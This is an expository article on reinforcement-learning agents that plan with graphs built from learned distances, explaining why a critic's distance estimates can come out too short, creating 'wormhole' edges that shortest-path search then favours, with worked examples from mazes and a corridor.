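# False shortcuts in graph-based goal-reaching: when a learned distance is too short

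## How an agent plans with learned distances and a graph

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, the environment returns a new state and a numerical reward, and training shifts the agent towards actions that bring a higher total reward. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the agent receives both its current state and a goal, which is another state it has to reach. A state could be a position in a maze, the joint angles of a robot or a camera image. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for this kind of learning, defines the aim as reaching any state from any other in as few steps as possible.

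Training produces a goal-conditioned policy, which chooses an action based on the current state and a goal state. Most methods also train a critic, a network that estimates the value of a state and action for a given goal, meaning the total reward the agent can expect from then on. Both learn from the replay buffer, which stores the states and transitions the agent has experienced. Some agents keep adding to the buffer during training, while agents in the offline setting learn from a fixed set of recordings.

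Policies of this kind are good at reaching nearby goals but bad at reaching distant ones. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2019), in *Search on the Replay Buffer*, showed this with a policy trained in two small two-dimensional mazes. Newer training methods have the same problem. In OGBench's mazes for a simulated four-legged robot (the "ant"), a standard method called GCIQL succeeds 71% of the time in the medium maze, 34% in the large one and never in the giant one. Those mazes differ in layout as well as size, so the comparison is a little rough. Opryshko, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Graph Search for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, made a cleaner comparison inside a single giant maze. They set goals n steps ahead on an expert's path, allowed each policy 1.5n steps to get there, and found that success fell as n grew.

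Part of the reason is how the critic learns. Training sets its estimate for one state from the reward for a single step plus its own estimate for the next state. Errors therefore accumulate over a long chain of estimates when the goal is 500 steps away, but over only a short chain when the goal is close. Mazes add another difficulty because the correct path to a distant goal often leads away from it at first, down a hallway and around a wall.

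With a graph, an agent can reach distant goals without a better policy. If the agent remembers states that lie between its position and the goal, a planner can choose a sequence of them and pass them to the policy one at a time, so the policy only has to make short trips. The planner needs a good estimate of which remembered states are close together.

### Reading a distance off the critic

The critic can supply that estimate, provided the reward has the right form. Eysenbach and colleagues use an old idea of Leslie Kaelbling's from 1993: the agent receives a reward of −1 at every step, and the episode ends when it gets close enough to the goal. A trip of d steps then earns −d in total. The best policy is the one that takes the fewest steps, and its value for a given start and goal is

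$$V = -d$$

Negating the value gives a number of steps. When the value comes from a trained network, this number is the learned distance, the network's estimate of how many steps the agent needs to get from one state to another. The distance can differ by direction, and it should, because dropping off a ledge takes fewer steps than climbing back up. The equation is exact only for the true value of the best policy, which a trained critic approximates, sometimes poorly.

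Many methods also discount future reward. They multiply a reward that arrives t steps from now by $g^t$, where g is a number slightly below 1. The total for a trip of d steps is then a geometric sum, $-(1 + g + g^2 + \dots + g^{d-1})$, which comes to

$$V = -\frac{1 - g^d}{1 - g}$$

Multiplying both sides by (1 − g) and rearranging gives $g^d = 1 + (1 - g)V$, and taking the logarithm to base g recovers the distance:

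$$d = \log_g\left(1 + (1 - g)V\right)$$

Test-Time Graph Search (TTGS), the planner that Opryshko and colleagues add to policies after their training has finished, gets most of its distances this way. (Where the reward is instead 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, the value is simply $g^d$, and d is $\log_g V$.)

With g = 0.99, a 10-step trip has a value of about −9.6, a 100-step trip −63.4, a 500-step trip −99.3 and a 1,000-step trip −99.996. No trip can have a value below −100. Long distances therefore have values that are very close together, and the same error in the value changes the estimate of a long distance far more than that of a short one. If the critic's value is too high by half a unit, a true distance of 10 steps comes out as about 9.5, while a true distance of 1,000 comes out as 526. The formula also fails if the network outputs −100 or less, because the logarithm then has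 no finite value. Opryshko and colleagues clip the values to just inside the permitted range before converting them, and set a minimum distance of one step.

### Search on the Replay Buffer

Eysenbach and colleagues used the undiscounted version. In their method, SoRB, a critic outputs a probability for each step count, with a last bin for all distances beyond a limit, and the planner uses the expected count.

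After training, SoRB takes a set of states from the replay buffer, 1,000 in most of the experiments, and makes each one a node. Because the agent has visited all of these states, the planner cannot route through images or positions that could not exist. The critic then predicts a distance for every ordered pair of nodes, which means nearly a million predictions for 1,000 nodes. Each prediction is the weight of a directed edge, and SoRB keeps only the edges with weights below a cap, MaxDist. Eysenbach and colleagues set MaxDist to 3 steps after finding that much larger and much smaller values both hurt performance.

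For each task, the agent temporarily adds the start and the goal to the graph, with edges from the start to the remembered states and from those states to the goal, under the same cap. Dijkstra's algorithm then finds the path with the smallest sum of edge weights. It works outward from the start, repeatedly picking the unvisited node with the smallest total so far, and stops when it picks the goal. The states along this path are the waypoints, and the agent gives the first one to the policy as its goal.

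SoRB repeats this choice at every step, and evaluating the whole graph with the critic each time would be slow. The implementation therefore computes the shortest paths between all pairs of remembered states in advance. At each step, the critic then predicts only the distances that involve the current state or the goal.

Before each action, SoRB compares the predicted distances to the first waypoint and the final goal. The policy heads for the waypoint if the waypoint is closer or if the goal lies beyond the length cap. Otherwise, it heads for the goal. With a cap of 3, an agent that is 2 predicted steps from its waypoint and 9 from the goal heads for the waypoint. Once both are 2 predicted steps away, it heads straight for the goal. If the graph contains no path, SoRB uses the policy without waypoints and directs it to the goal.

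In the two-dimensional mazes, waypoints from the graph let a policy that had failed at distant goals reach goals over 100 steps away, with little loss of success as the distance grew. Eysenbach and colleagues used the same policy with and without the graph, so the gain came from the waypoints.

The main test of SoRB, in 2019, was harder. The agent moved through a simulated house by stepping north, south, east or west. It saw panoramic images but had no map and no record of its own movements. The test used 30 random pairs of start and goal at each distance from 2 to 20 steps, and the agent succeeded if it came within a metre of the goal in at most 100 steps. The experiment was repeated with 5 random seeds. SoRB succeeded about 90% of the time across the whole range of distances, while every earlier method tested got worse quickly as the distance to the goal increased.

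That result is strong for its date but narrow, because twenty steps is not far and the agent was tested in the house where it had trained. Eysenbach and colleagues chose the house by hand (a single storey, several rooms) and report nearly identical results in a second one. They also trained an agent on 100 houses and tested it in 22 others, where it built its graph from 1,000 random observations of each house. It reached almost 80% of goals at 10 steps and 40% at 20, while the policy without the graph reached less than 20% at 10 steps and close to nothing at 20. The graph still helped a great deal in new houses, but the agent did not match the 90% it had reached in the house where it trained.

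*Semi-parametric Topological Memory for Navigation* (Savinov, Dosovitskiy and Koltun, 2018) introduced SPTM, a forerunner of SoRB that builds a graph from a five-minute recording of a walk through a maze. It uses a network that only classifies pairs of images as near or far, trained on near pairs at most 20 time steps apart and far pairs at least 100 apart. SPTM links consecutive frames, as well as frames that the network rates as very close. It then plans a path with Dijkstra's algorithm, and a second network, trained for short-range movement, steers the agent towards the furthest waypoint that still looks reachable.

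### The false short edge

All of these planners treat the learned distances as correct. Suppose the critic predicts 2 steps between two states that are really 60 steps apart, perhaps because a thin wall separates them or because two corridors look the same. The planner adds an edge between them, the shortest path uses that edge, and the agent heads for a waypoint that is much farther away than planned. This is a false short edge, a graph edge whose learned distance is small although the agent cannot make the transition in close to that many steps. In the SoRB paper, Eysenbach and colleagues call such an error a "wormhole", since the resulting plan assumes that the agent can "teleport" from one distant state to another. They trained several critics and combined their estimates, largely to guard against this error. Emmons, Jain and colleagues (2020) use the same term in *Sparse Graphical Memory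 for Robust Planning* for edges between look-alike places, and it was still in use in 2026, in the work on TTGS.

### Where researchers test these planners

Emmons and colleagues noted in 2020 that the simulated houses are no longer public, so the evidence on false short edges comes mostly from other environments. One is PointEnv, a two-dimensional maze from the SoRB experiments. The agent is a point that observes its coordinates and moves by small displacements. Emmons and colleagues made the maze harder by thinning its walls, so that two points with nearly identical coordinates can be on opposite sides of a wall, with a long path between them.

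ViZDoom and SafetyGym give the agent first-person camera images instead of coordinates. ViZDoom is built on the video game Doom, and the agent picks from a fixed list of actions. Emmons and colleagues used the same ViZDoom maze as SPTM, and crossing it can take 5,000 steps. SafetyGym, from OpenAI, has continuous actions. Both environments reuse wall textures, which causes perceptual aliasing, where two distant places give nearly the same observation. When Emmons and colleagues ran two well-known reinforcement learning algorithms without a graph, success was close to zero in all three environments, and the agents reached only nearby goals.

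The OGBench mazes are the most recent of these tests. Park and colleagues built them for the offline setting, with three bodies to control: a point, an ant with 8 degrees of freedom, and a humanoid with 21. The mazes come in medium, large and giant sizes, and the giant maze is twice the size of the large one. The longest task takes at least roughly 600 steps for the point, 1,000 for the ant and 3,000 for the humanoid. Each maze has five fixed pairs of start and goal, with slight random variation, and the score is the average success rate over the five.

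The mazes come with three kinds of recorded data, and the choice of data matters as much as the size of the maze. The "navigate" data come from a noisy expert that travels to one random goal after another, so they include complete long routes. The "stitch" data contain only short trips of at most four maze cells, and the agent has to join up to eight of them to complete a task. In the giant ant maze with "stitch" data, the best of the six methods that Park and colleagues benchmarked succeeded 2% of the time. The "explore" data, which exist only for the ant, record it moving in a new random direction every ten steps, with a lot of noise added. They cover the maze widely but contain hardly any purposeful movement.

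## How a learned distance comes to be too short

A learned distance can be too short when the two states never occurred on the same recorded trip. A planner that joins up short trips needs such distances, but training provides few examples of these pairs. The distance can also be too short because two places look alike, a wall runs between two neighbouring positions, the agent cannot reach the goal at all, or a recorded trip was lucky. Researchers have observed the effects of look-alike images and walls directly, on maps of the learned distance. The evidence for the other causes is mostly arithmetic, single examples and inferences from success rates.

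### Pairs missing from the training data

An agent often fails to reach its assigned goal, and a failed trip contains little information about how to get there. After the trip, hindsight relabelling replaces the assigned goal with a state that the agent did reach later in the trip. This gives the critic many examples of successful travel, but they all run from an earlier to a later state of the same trajectory.

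A graph also needs distances for the other pairs of images, which can make up nearly all of the data. Emmons and colleagues recorded 100 episodes of 200 random actions each in ViZDoom, for a total of 20,100 images. Of the about 404 million ordered pairs of these images, only about 2 million, or 0.5%, run from an earlier to a later image of the same episode.

In SoRB's house experiments, Eysenbach and colleagues drew 80% of training goals from within 4 steps of the start, because this improved the policy, and cut off every episode after 20 steps. They also tried relabelling, which hurt the policy without the graph and made no difference with it. They say wormholes arise because a single critic can be badly wrong about pairs it never trained on. This is plausible, but they did not compare the critic's errors on pairs inside and outside its training data.

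It also doesn't explain why an unfamiliar pair should get a short distance instead of a long one. *Conservative Offline Goal-Conditioned Implicit V-Learning* (Ke, Lin and colleagues, 2025) offers one reason. It calls a pair of states in-trajectory if some recorded trajectory visits the first state and later the second, and cross-trajectory otherwise. A cross-trajectory pair is connected if a chain of recorded transitions, taken from several trajectories, leads from one state to the other. Otherwise, it is unconnected. The agent might still be able to travel between unconnected states, since the term describes only what was recorded.

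In an example from Ke and colleagues, the recordings contain a step from state A to state B, a step from B to the goal, and a step from A to state C, but no step out of C. Every step gives a reward of −1 and there is no discounting, so the correct values are −1 for B and −2 for A. Training never corrects the value of C, so it stays at its initial value, which they suppose is 0, the value of a state already at the goal. From A, going to B is then worth −1 − 1 = −2, while going to C is worth −1 + 0 = −1. Training uses the higher value, so the learned distance from A to the goal becomes 1 step instead of 2, and the policy heads for C.

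Ke and colleagues also derive a limit on how far such errors can spread. For a fixed goal, and leaving out randomness in the environment, the error e at state s after k rounds of training satisfies

$$e_k(s) \le \delta_k(s) + g \max_a e_{k-1}(s')$$

where δ is the error of the latest update itself, g is the discount factor and s′ is the state that action a leads to. A large error at one state can therefore pass to the states just before it. The formula is an upper limit, so it allows for this without proving that it happens.

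Adding cross-trajectory pairs to training, the obvious fix, did not improve success when Ke and colleagues tried it in OGBench's large point maze. They used GCIVL, a close relative of GCIQL that learns values for states alone. They took between 50% and 100% of the goals from the same trajectory and drew the rest at random from all the data. With "navigate" data, success was highest when every goal came from the same trajectory. With "stitch" data, the policy failed at every setting. They attribute this to inflated values for unconnected pairs, and propose penalising the values of random pairs. The experiment measured success, not distances, so it supports their explanation only indirectly.

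There are also reasons to doubt that the starting value explains much in practice. Updating the network on one pair changes its output for others, so no estimate stays at its starting value. SoRB's critic outputs probabilities over step counts, which a new network typically spreads fairly evenly, so its first estimate would be about half the maximum step count, not zero. Learned distances to unfamiliar goals aren't always short, either. In robot manipulation tasks, where the goals often lie far from the recorded data, Opryshko and colleagues found that the learned distances between the data and the goals were long, and TTGS fell back on the policy without waypoints.

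A more general reason is that neural networks tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs. The estimate for a pair of states that was not in the training data therefore depends on the trained pairs it resembles. If it resembles a pair only a few steps apart, its learned distance will be short, even if its own states are far apart.

### Distant places that look the same

The most direct evidence for this comes from ViZDoom, where Emmons and colleagues got their distances from SPTM's near-or-far classifier, which they trained further. They computed the distance from one reference image to stored images from all over the maze, and coloured each stored image's position by that distance. Most of the images with a short distance lay around the agent, as they should, but several more clusters lay in other parts of the maze where the view was similar.

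Emmons and colleagues also show a plan that one of these errors ruined, which they produced without pessimistic aggregation or cleanup. The waypoints are closely spaced for much of the way, then jump between two identical walls in different parts of the maze. The agent cannot make that jump, so it cannot carry out the plan. When they combined the distances pessimistically over consecutive images, they got fewer false matches, though some remained.

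More training on the same images would not solve this, because the images do not contain the information needed to tell the two places apart. The classifier correctly learns to rate two pictures of one wall, taken a moment apart, as close. It then gives the same rating to a picture of an identical wall 300 steps away. Aliasing also depends on how the agent explores. Emmons and colleagues point out that random exploration suffers from a lot of aliasing, whereas a human demonstrator mostly stays in the middle of the hallways. They name aliasing as the main source of error in ViZDoom.

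### Neighbouring positions with a wall between them

Coordinates remove this ambiguity, but a wall can still make the learned distance too short. An action in PointEnv moves the agent by at most one unit along each axis, so in open space the distance to a fixed goal changes by roughly one step per unit. If a wall is 0.1 units thick and the way around it takes 60 steps, the correct distance jumps by 60 steps across those 0.1 units. A network that has learned a gentle slope almost everywhere tends to smooth over the jump, so it gives positions just behind the wall too short a distance.

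A thick wall causes less trouble because it keeps the states on either side further apart, so the estimated distance has more space in which to rise. Emmons and colleagues thinned the walls of PointEnv to remove this margin. SoRB's graph then contained edges that ran through the walls, and its planning failed.

They redesigned the maze to expose the error, so their result doesn't show how common it is elsewhere. Kang, Kim and Oh (2026), in *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, found the same error in an ordinary OGBench maze, the large ant maze with "stitch" data. In their plots of the values GCIVL learned for several goals, states close to the goal in a straight line had high values even when walls forced a long detour.

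Kang and colleagues tested whether the leak came from the training objective or from the network. They used a second method, QRL, which has a different objective and a network called IQE. IQE builds in the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct trip is never longer than a trip via a third place. QRL with IQE showed no leak, and the leak shrank when they trained GCIVL with IQE. QRL with an ordinary network failed to learn usable values. This is good evidence that the ordinary network causes much of the leak.

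Kang and colleagues saw the same fault when they trained ordinary networks with two other methods. With one version of CRL, a contrastive method, the learned values leaked through walls, and with another they mostly had irregular ripples across the whole maze. Leaking is therefore only one way learned values depart from true distances. All of this evidence is plots from a single dataset, and Kang and colleagues did not count how many pairs would have a learned distance short enough for an edge.

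Not every violation of the triangle inequality produces a false short edge. Opryshko and colleagues found that distances derived from critics violate the inequality, but that within the range of distances TTGS plans with, the violations were too small to distort its shortest paths much.

Networks that are not critics make a similar mistake. *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (2026) studies world models in which a network called an encoder compresses observations and the model predicts future observations in that compressed form. The paper measures the distance between two observations in the same form. One test environment has two rooms joined by a single doorway at the bottom. For a goal in the right-hand room, every encoder tested placed much of the left-hand room close to the goal. The encoders mostly ranked neighbouring states correctly by distance to the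 goal when the states were three transitions away from it, but at 12 transitions the ranking was no better than chance.

### Estimates that hold only near the agent

*Adjust Planning Strategies to Accommodate Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chen, 2020) shows a critic giving distances that are too short, both through a wall and between points that are far apart. Chen trained an agent in one of the two-dimensional mazes from the SoRB experiments, with less random noise in its movements, and plotted the critic's values around the point (33, 33). The values were accurate only in a small area around that point. The critic also gave a short distance in a far corner, at (5, 7), so a graph with waypoints at both points would contain an edge between them. If the plot uses the same units as the agent's actions, that trip would take about 28 steps even without walls. Chen's procedure settled on a maximum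 edge length of about 5.

Similar observations cannot explain this edge, because the two positions are far apart in coordinates as well. Chen does not give a cause. Perhaps training included too few pairs that far apart to constrain the estimate, but this is a conjecture based on one plot.

When Chen trained an agent for 40,000 steps instead of 200,000, its distance estimates were longer overall, so too little training does not shorten distances in general, either. Chen's remedy is to lower the maximum edge length when the agent too often fails to follow the planner's paths.

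### Goals out of reach

Some trips are impossible, such as climbing back up a high ledge. With a reward of −1 per step and no discounting, the true value for an unreachable goal is minus infinity. An ordinary network outputs a finite number, so it always gives such a goal a finite distance.

Each update sets the value of a state to −1 plus the value of the next state, so the values for an unreachable goal keep falling as long as training continues. An unreachable pair that has had few updates can therefore still have a short distance. Eysenbach and colleagues considered clipping the values to a fixed range but found networks with clipped values hard to train, which is one reason SoRB's critic has a last bin for all distances beyond its limit.

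A bookkeeping mistake can produce much shorter distances. At the end of an episode, the program can set a flag that means no further rewards will follow. This is correct if the agent has reached the goal, but episodes in the simulated house also ended after 20 steps if it had not. If the program set the flag then too, the update for the last step would contain only the reward of −1, and the learned distance from that state would be 1 step, however far away the goal was. The state before it would get a distance of 2, and so on back to 20 at the start of the episode. With SoRB's cap of 3 steps, the planner could then draw edges from the last few states of a failed episode to the missed goal.

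Eysenbach and colleagues set the flag only when the agent reached the goal, and they advise others to think carefully about this choice. They report no experiment with the wrong flags. The effect follows from the update rule, so it hardly needs an experiment to establish it, but how often it has caused wormholes in practice is unknown.

### Recorded trips that got lucky

So far, each action has had a predictable result. When results are random, the recordings can include trips that succeeded by luck. *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) argues that such trips make the values too optimistic, and calls the result a "path mirage". Its example is OGBench's teleport maze, where an agent that enters a "black hole" comes out at one of three exits at random, one of which can be a dead end.

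GCIQL and GCIVL are especially prone to this because they give more weight to errors that would raise a value than to errors that would lower it, which moves the value towards the best recorded outcome. That makes sense if a good action led to the outcome, but the value comes out too high if the outcome was due to luck.

Suppose that one exit is 10 steps from the goal and the other two are 200 steps away. The average is about 137 steps. With a weight of 0.9 for raising the value and 0.1 for lowering it, a setting that Kang and colleagues use in mazes, the learned value v is the one at which the two sides balance:

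$$0.9\,(-10 - v) = 2 \times 0.1\,(v + 200)$$

The solution is v ≈ −45, so the learned distance is 45 steps, while the average trip takes 137. Such an edge is less bad than one through a wall, because the agent gets a short trip one time in three. It is still a poor basis for a plan if the other exits lead somewhere the agent cannot leave.

### Errors that discounting magnifies

Discounting can also make a learned distance too short, because long trips have similar values and a small error in value becomes a large error in distance. With g = 0.99, a true distance of 400 steps has a value of −98.2. If the critic's value is too high by 1, the formula gives 356 steps, 44 too few. For a true distance of 10 steps, the same error removes only about 1 step. A value that is too low by 1 has a larger effect on the long distance, turning 400 steps into 481.

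Randomness shortens the learned distance further, because the critic learns the average of the discounted values rather than the average number of steps. If a trip takes either 10 or 1,000 steps with equal probability, its average length is 505 steps. The average of the two discounted values is −54.8, which the formula converts to 79 steps.

These are big errors, but they rarely create a false short edge. For a distance of 400 steps to come out as 10, the value would have to rise from −98.2 to −9.6, an error of almost 89. Discounting alone does not produce errors of that size, but it does blur the differences between distant states. Ke and colleagues plotted GCIVL's values in the giant point maze with "stitch" data and found them almost flat, at around −200, for all states far from the goal. States in one corner had about the same value as states in another corner that was much further away.

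Moving g closer to 1 reduces the magnification. With g = 0.999, an error of 1 changes a 400-step estimate by only about 1.5 steps. But the errors themselves may then grow. Kang and colleagues took pairs of states on an expert's path and measured how often a critic gave the later state the higher value. A perfect critic would score 1, and random ordering would score 0.5. As they raised g, the scores of ordinary networks dropped quickly, in some cases to nearly 0.5. Yet they argue that the giant mazes need a g above 0.995, because the signal from the goal would otherwise fade before it reached the distant states.

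## Why shortest-path search selects the distances that are too short

Many of a critic's learned distances are too long and others are too short, but the planner is more likely to use the ones that are too short. It picks the route with the smallest total, and a total can be small because the route is short or because some of its learned distances are too short. The more routes the graph contains, the more likely it is that an error produced the smallest total.

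### Unbiased errors still make plans too optimistic

Suppose the learned distances are unbiased, so that the errors average out to zero. Let $L_p$ be the true length of route p, and $\hat{L}_p$ the sum of the learned distances along it. Whatever the errors are, the smallest total is never larger than the total for any particular route q:

$$\min_p \hat{L}_p \le \hat{L}_q$$

Averaging both sides over the possible errors, and choosing as q the route with the lowest average total, gives

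$$E\left[\min_p \hat{L}_p\right] \le \min_p E\left[\hat{L}_p\right]$$

With unbiased distances, the right-hand side is the true length of the shortest route. The chosen route cannot be shorter than that, so on average its predicted length is at most its true length. This holds for any error distribution, even if the errors are correlated. The two sides are equal only if the truly shortest route has the smallest predicted length every time.

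Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, made the same argument about decisions in general. If people choose the option with the highest estimated value, they should expect it to be worth less than the estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased. With three equally good options and independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is on average 0.85 too high. The effect shrinks when the options differ in true value. According to the corrected simulation results in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007), the average overestimate is 0.54 when neighbouring options are 1 apart in true value, and 0.07 when they are 3 apart.

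A planner minimises, so its totals come out too low. It can also choose edges with underestimated distances at every stage of the route. For example, a trip might have ten stages with three parallel edges at each stage, where every edge has a true length of 3 steps and the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1 step. The smallest of three learned distances is on average 0.85 steps too short, so the planner predicts about 21.5 steps for a trip that takes 30. If it could only choose between three separate routes of ten edges each, it would predict about 27.3. These figures only illustrate the mechanism, because errors in a real graph are not independent: the critic treats similar pairs of states similarly.

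The optimism in this example is harmless because every route is passable and takes 30 steps. The harm comes from rare, very large errors. If the critic wrongly put one pair in 10,000 below the length cap, a graph with 1,000 nodes would contain about 100 false short edges, even if the critic's average error were tiny. Emmons and colleagues warn that the planner can exploit a single such edge, and say that wormholes create an "attractor" for path planning.

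### One false edge in a corridor

Places 1 to 12 lie in order along a corridor. Neighbouring places are 3 steps apart in both directions, so walking from one end to the other takes 33 steps. The corridor bends back on itself halfway along, which puts places 2 and 11 on opposite sides of a thin wall. The graph has an edge in each direction between neighbours, and the critic predicts their lengths correctly. Its only error is to predict 3 steps from place 2 to place 11, when the true distance is 27. The graph therefore also contains a false edge from 2 to 11.

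For a trip from 1 to 12, the planner now returns the route 1-2-11-12, with a predicted length of 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 steps. The correct route is still in the graph, but the planner doesn't choose it because it is longer, at 33 steps.

Let D(x, y) be the length of the shortest route from x to y that avoids the false edge. An edge from a to b with learned distance w changes the plan from start s to goal t if

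$$D(s, a) + w + D(b, t) < D(s, t)$$

In the corridor, a is 2, b is 11 and w is 3 steps. Dividing everything by 3 gives, for trips towards the higher numbers,

$$|s - 2| + 1 + |11 - t| < t - s$$

From place 3 to place 9, the left side is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 and the right side is 6, so the plan uses the false edge. From 3 to 8, both sides equal 5, and the planner could return either route. Checking every pair gives this table:

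| Start | Goals for which the plan uses the false edge | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 to 12 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 to 12 | 5 |
| 3 | 9 to 12 | 4 |
| 4 | 10 to 12 | 3 |
| 5 | 11 and 12 | 2 |
| 6 or higher | none | 0 |

One false edge diverts the planned paths for 19 of the 66 forward pairs, including all 15 pairs at least 21 steps apart and none of the pairs 15 steps apart or less. The agent loses its good plans for distant goals, which are the ones it needs a graph for. Some of the new plans start in the wrong direction. To get from place 5 to place 12, the agent first walks 9 steps back to place 2, because the planner predicts 15 steps that way and 21 along the corridor.

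A smaller error would also affect the plan. If the critic had predicted 20 steps from 2 to 11, the end-to-end route through the false edge would still have been shorter, at 26 steps instead of 33. A cap on edge length could remove a 20-step edge, but it could not remove the false 3-step edge without also removing the correct edges, which have the same predicted length.

### When a distance is too long

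If there is no false edge but the critic doubles a correct distance, predicting 6 steps from place 6 to place 7 instead of 3, the predicted length of the whole trip rises from 33 to 36 steps. The agent gets the same waypoints as with the correct distance and still arrives after 33 steps.

In a graph with other routes, the planner might take a detour to avoid the overestimated edge. If the estimate for that edge is e steps too long and all the others are correct, the best route's predicted length is at most e steps more than its true length. The planner takes a detour only if its predicted length is no greater than the best route's, so the agent loses at most e steps.

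The same limit applies to a distance that is too short, as long as the agent can make the trip. If the policy could find its way from 2 to 11, the route 1-2-11-12 would take 3 + 27 + 3 = 33 steps, and the false edge would not lengthen this trip. The false edge does harm because the policy is unreliable over 27 steps. When a distance is too long, the trip is easier for the policy than predicted.

In a graph built from a critic, the search uses the estimated distances as edge lengths, so nothing corrects an estimate that is too short during the search. The A* algorithm, by contrast, needs estimates that are never too long. It uses its estimate of the remaining distance to decide which places to examine first, but it compares routes by their true edge lengths, so an estimate that is too short only adds computation.

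*WildOS* (2026), a planner for robots searching for objects outdoors, also guards against estimates that are too short. A straight line to the goal can cross ground that the robot has already explored or found blocked, so WildOS uses the length of a path around that ground. But it counts unexplored ground as free, so its distances there can still be too short.

Overestimates become serious when they remove edges. With a length cap of 5 steps, the planner would leave out the edge from node 6 to node 7, which the critic estimates at 6 steps. This would cut the corridor in two and leave 36 of the 66 forward pairs without a path, more pairs than the false edge diverted. For those pairs, SoRB would send the agent towards the goal without waypoints. *DHRL* (2022), another graph planner, instead chooses a path to the reachable node closest to its target.

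When Opryshko and colleagues removed every edge above a fixed length in the giant ant maze with "stitch" data, the graph had no path to the goal in 99% of episodes. They attribute this to noisy values, but the sampled states could also have been too far apart to begin with, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations. Still, a missing path is easy to detect before the agent moves, whereas a path through a false short edge looks like a good plan.

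### Following the bad plan

Suppose the agent in the corridor follows the route 1-2-11-12. After 3 steps it reaches place 2, and the planner gives it place 11 as its next goal. The policy steers the agent toward the other side of the wall, and the agent stops against the wall.

Replanning at every step does not help SoRB, because the learned distances between remembered states stay fixed during the episode and SoRB does not record that the agent failed to get through. The agent has hardly moved, so the critic probably gives almost the same distances from its new position as from place 2. The shortest path runs through the false edge again, and the policy gets the same waypoint. With the 100-step limit used in the house experiments, the agent would spend the remaining 97 steps at the wall.

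Random movements could push the agent away, but the next plan would usually bring it back. For a trip to place 12, the shortest path uses the false edge from any of places 1 to 5. The two routes tie at place 6, so the agent would have to drift at least 12 steps along the corridor, against its instructions, before it had an even chance of getting the right plan.

Replanning works if each failure changes the graph. *Leveraging Experience in Lazy Search* (2021) describes a family of planners that also start with edges that may be invalid. They test edges on the current shortest path, discard any that fail and search again. They return a path only once they have verified all of its edges and ruled out every shorter path. In the corridor, such a planner would find that the edge from 2 to 11 was invalid and then return the 33-step route. It needs a reliable test of each edge, however, and an agent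 with only learned distances may have to attempt the trip to find out. (Emmons and colleagues have it do this, deleting the edges it fails to cross.)

Opryshko and colleagues tested replanning without such changes. TTGS normally plans once per episode, but their variant planned again if the agent strayed too far from its current waypoint, at most once every 50 steps. In the giant humanoid maze with "stitch" data, the agent replanned in 98% of episodes, and success fell from 78% to 33%. They attribute the drop to the agent switching back and forth between paths. In the large ant maze with "explore" data, success rose from 26% to 50%, but results varied by more than 30 percentage points between training runs. In most other state-based mazes, replanning made little difference.

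These experiments did not isolate false short edges, and this kind of replanning might not start in the corridor. If the critic also measures how far the agent has strayed, it estimates that the agent at the wall is 3 steps from its waypoint, so the agent appears to be on course.

Trying again can work when the edge is only unreliable. In the teleport maze, Bae and colleagues show how an ordinary edge cost can lead a planner into a black hole because it is nearby. Suppose that one exit is a dead end, another leads to the goal and the third returns the agent to the start. If the planner chooses the black hole every time, the chance p of eventually reaching the goal satisfies

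$$p = \frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{3}p$$

This gives p = 1/2, up from 1/3 for a single attempt. In the other half of cases, the agent ends up in the dead end, even if a slower but completely safe route was available.

### Better search finds the same edge

Dijkstra's algorithm is exact, so any other exact algorithm would return the same 9-step plan in the corridor, perhaps faster. An algorithm that missed some edges could return a better plan by accident.

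Opryshko and colleagues found a similar effect when they gave the planner more edges. For a comparison with TTGS, they linked each of 4,000 states to its k nearest neighbours by straight-line distance, which ignores walls. In the giant humanoid maze, the success rate was 59% with 10 neighbours, 19% with 20 and 3% with 50. In the giant ant maze, it fell from 67% with 20 neighbours to 10% with 50. The graphs always contained a path to the goal at these settings.

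Adding neighbours does not remove any routes, so the larger graph still contained the good routes from the smaller one, but the search found others with a smaller total estimated distance. Opryshko and colleagues attribute the drop to wormhole-like shortcuts. Part of it might come from edges that are correctly measured but too long for the policy. Since walls can only make a straight-line distance too short, this test is more one-sided than a test with a critic would be.

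More nodes mean more pairs, but they do not necessarily make plans worse. When Opryshko and colleagues increased the number of nodes in TTGS from 125 to 8,000, success in the giant humanoid maze rose from 10% to 79%, even though the number of pairs grew about 4,000-fold. A denser graph also contains more short trips that the policy can make, and TTGS penalises long edges. Eysenbach and colleagues cut the number of remembered states in SoRB from 1,000 to 100 and saw no noticeable change in success.

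False short edges do not explain every failure. When Opryshko and colleagues inspected failed runs of TTGS, they found that runs usually failed because the policy got stuck or overshot on a short trip, not because the plan was impossible. The inspection was informal and the planner's penalty was switched on, so it provides little evidence about how often raw distances lead to bad plans.

The selection effect also occurs outside the search. TTGS starts each path at the remembered state with the smallest learned distance from the agent, and ends it at the one with the smallest learned distance to the goal. Each choice takes the minimum of 4,000 estimates. If a distant place looks like the agent's surroundings, the planner could start the path there, and the whole plan would be wrong even if all its edges were correct.

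### Why the policy may still work

A critic can give poor distances for planning and still support a good policy, because the policy only compares actions for one state and one goal at a time. Let Q(s, a, t) be the critic's value for taking action a in state s when the goal is t. If the critic adds the same error c(s, t) to the value of every action, the best action does not change:

$$\arg\max_a \left[Q(s,a,t) + c(s,t)\right] = \arg\max_a Q(s,a,t)$$

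Without discounting, however, the learned distance changes by −c(s, t). If c is 24, a distance of 27 steps becomes 3. The planner adds distances for different pairs of states, each with its own error, so the errors do not cancel as they do when the policy compares actions.

An unsuccessful experiment by Eysenbach and colleagues may reflect this difference. During training, they replaced the predicted distance in each update with the length of the path found by search whenever that was shorter. Learning slowed and sometimes failed to converge. They suspect that training depends more on the relative values of two actions than on the exact value of either. The selection effect could also explain the result, since repeatedly taking the smaller of two noisy estimates pushes the learned distances down. They did not test either explanation.

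The policy and the planner also depend on different pairs of states. Along the correct route through the corridor, the policy only travels between neighbours, which account for 22 of the 132 ordered pairs. It can do this perfectly even if the critic is badly wrong about the distance from 2 to 11. The planner evaluates all 132 pairs when it builds the graph, and a single error among the other 110 can ruin a plan.

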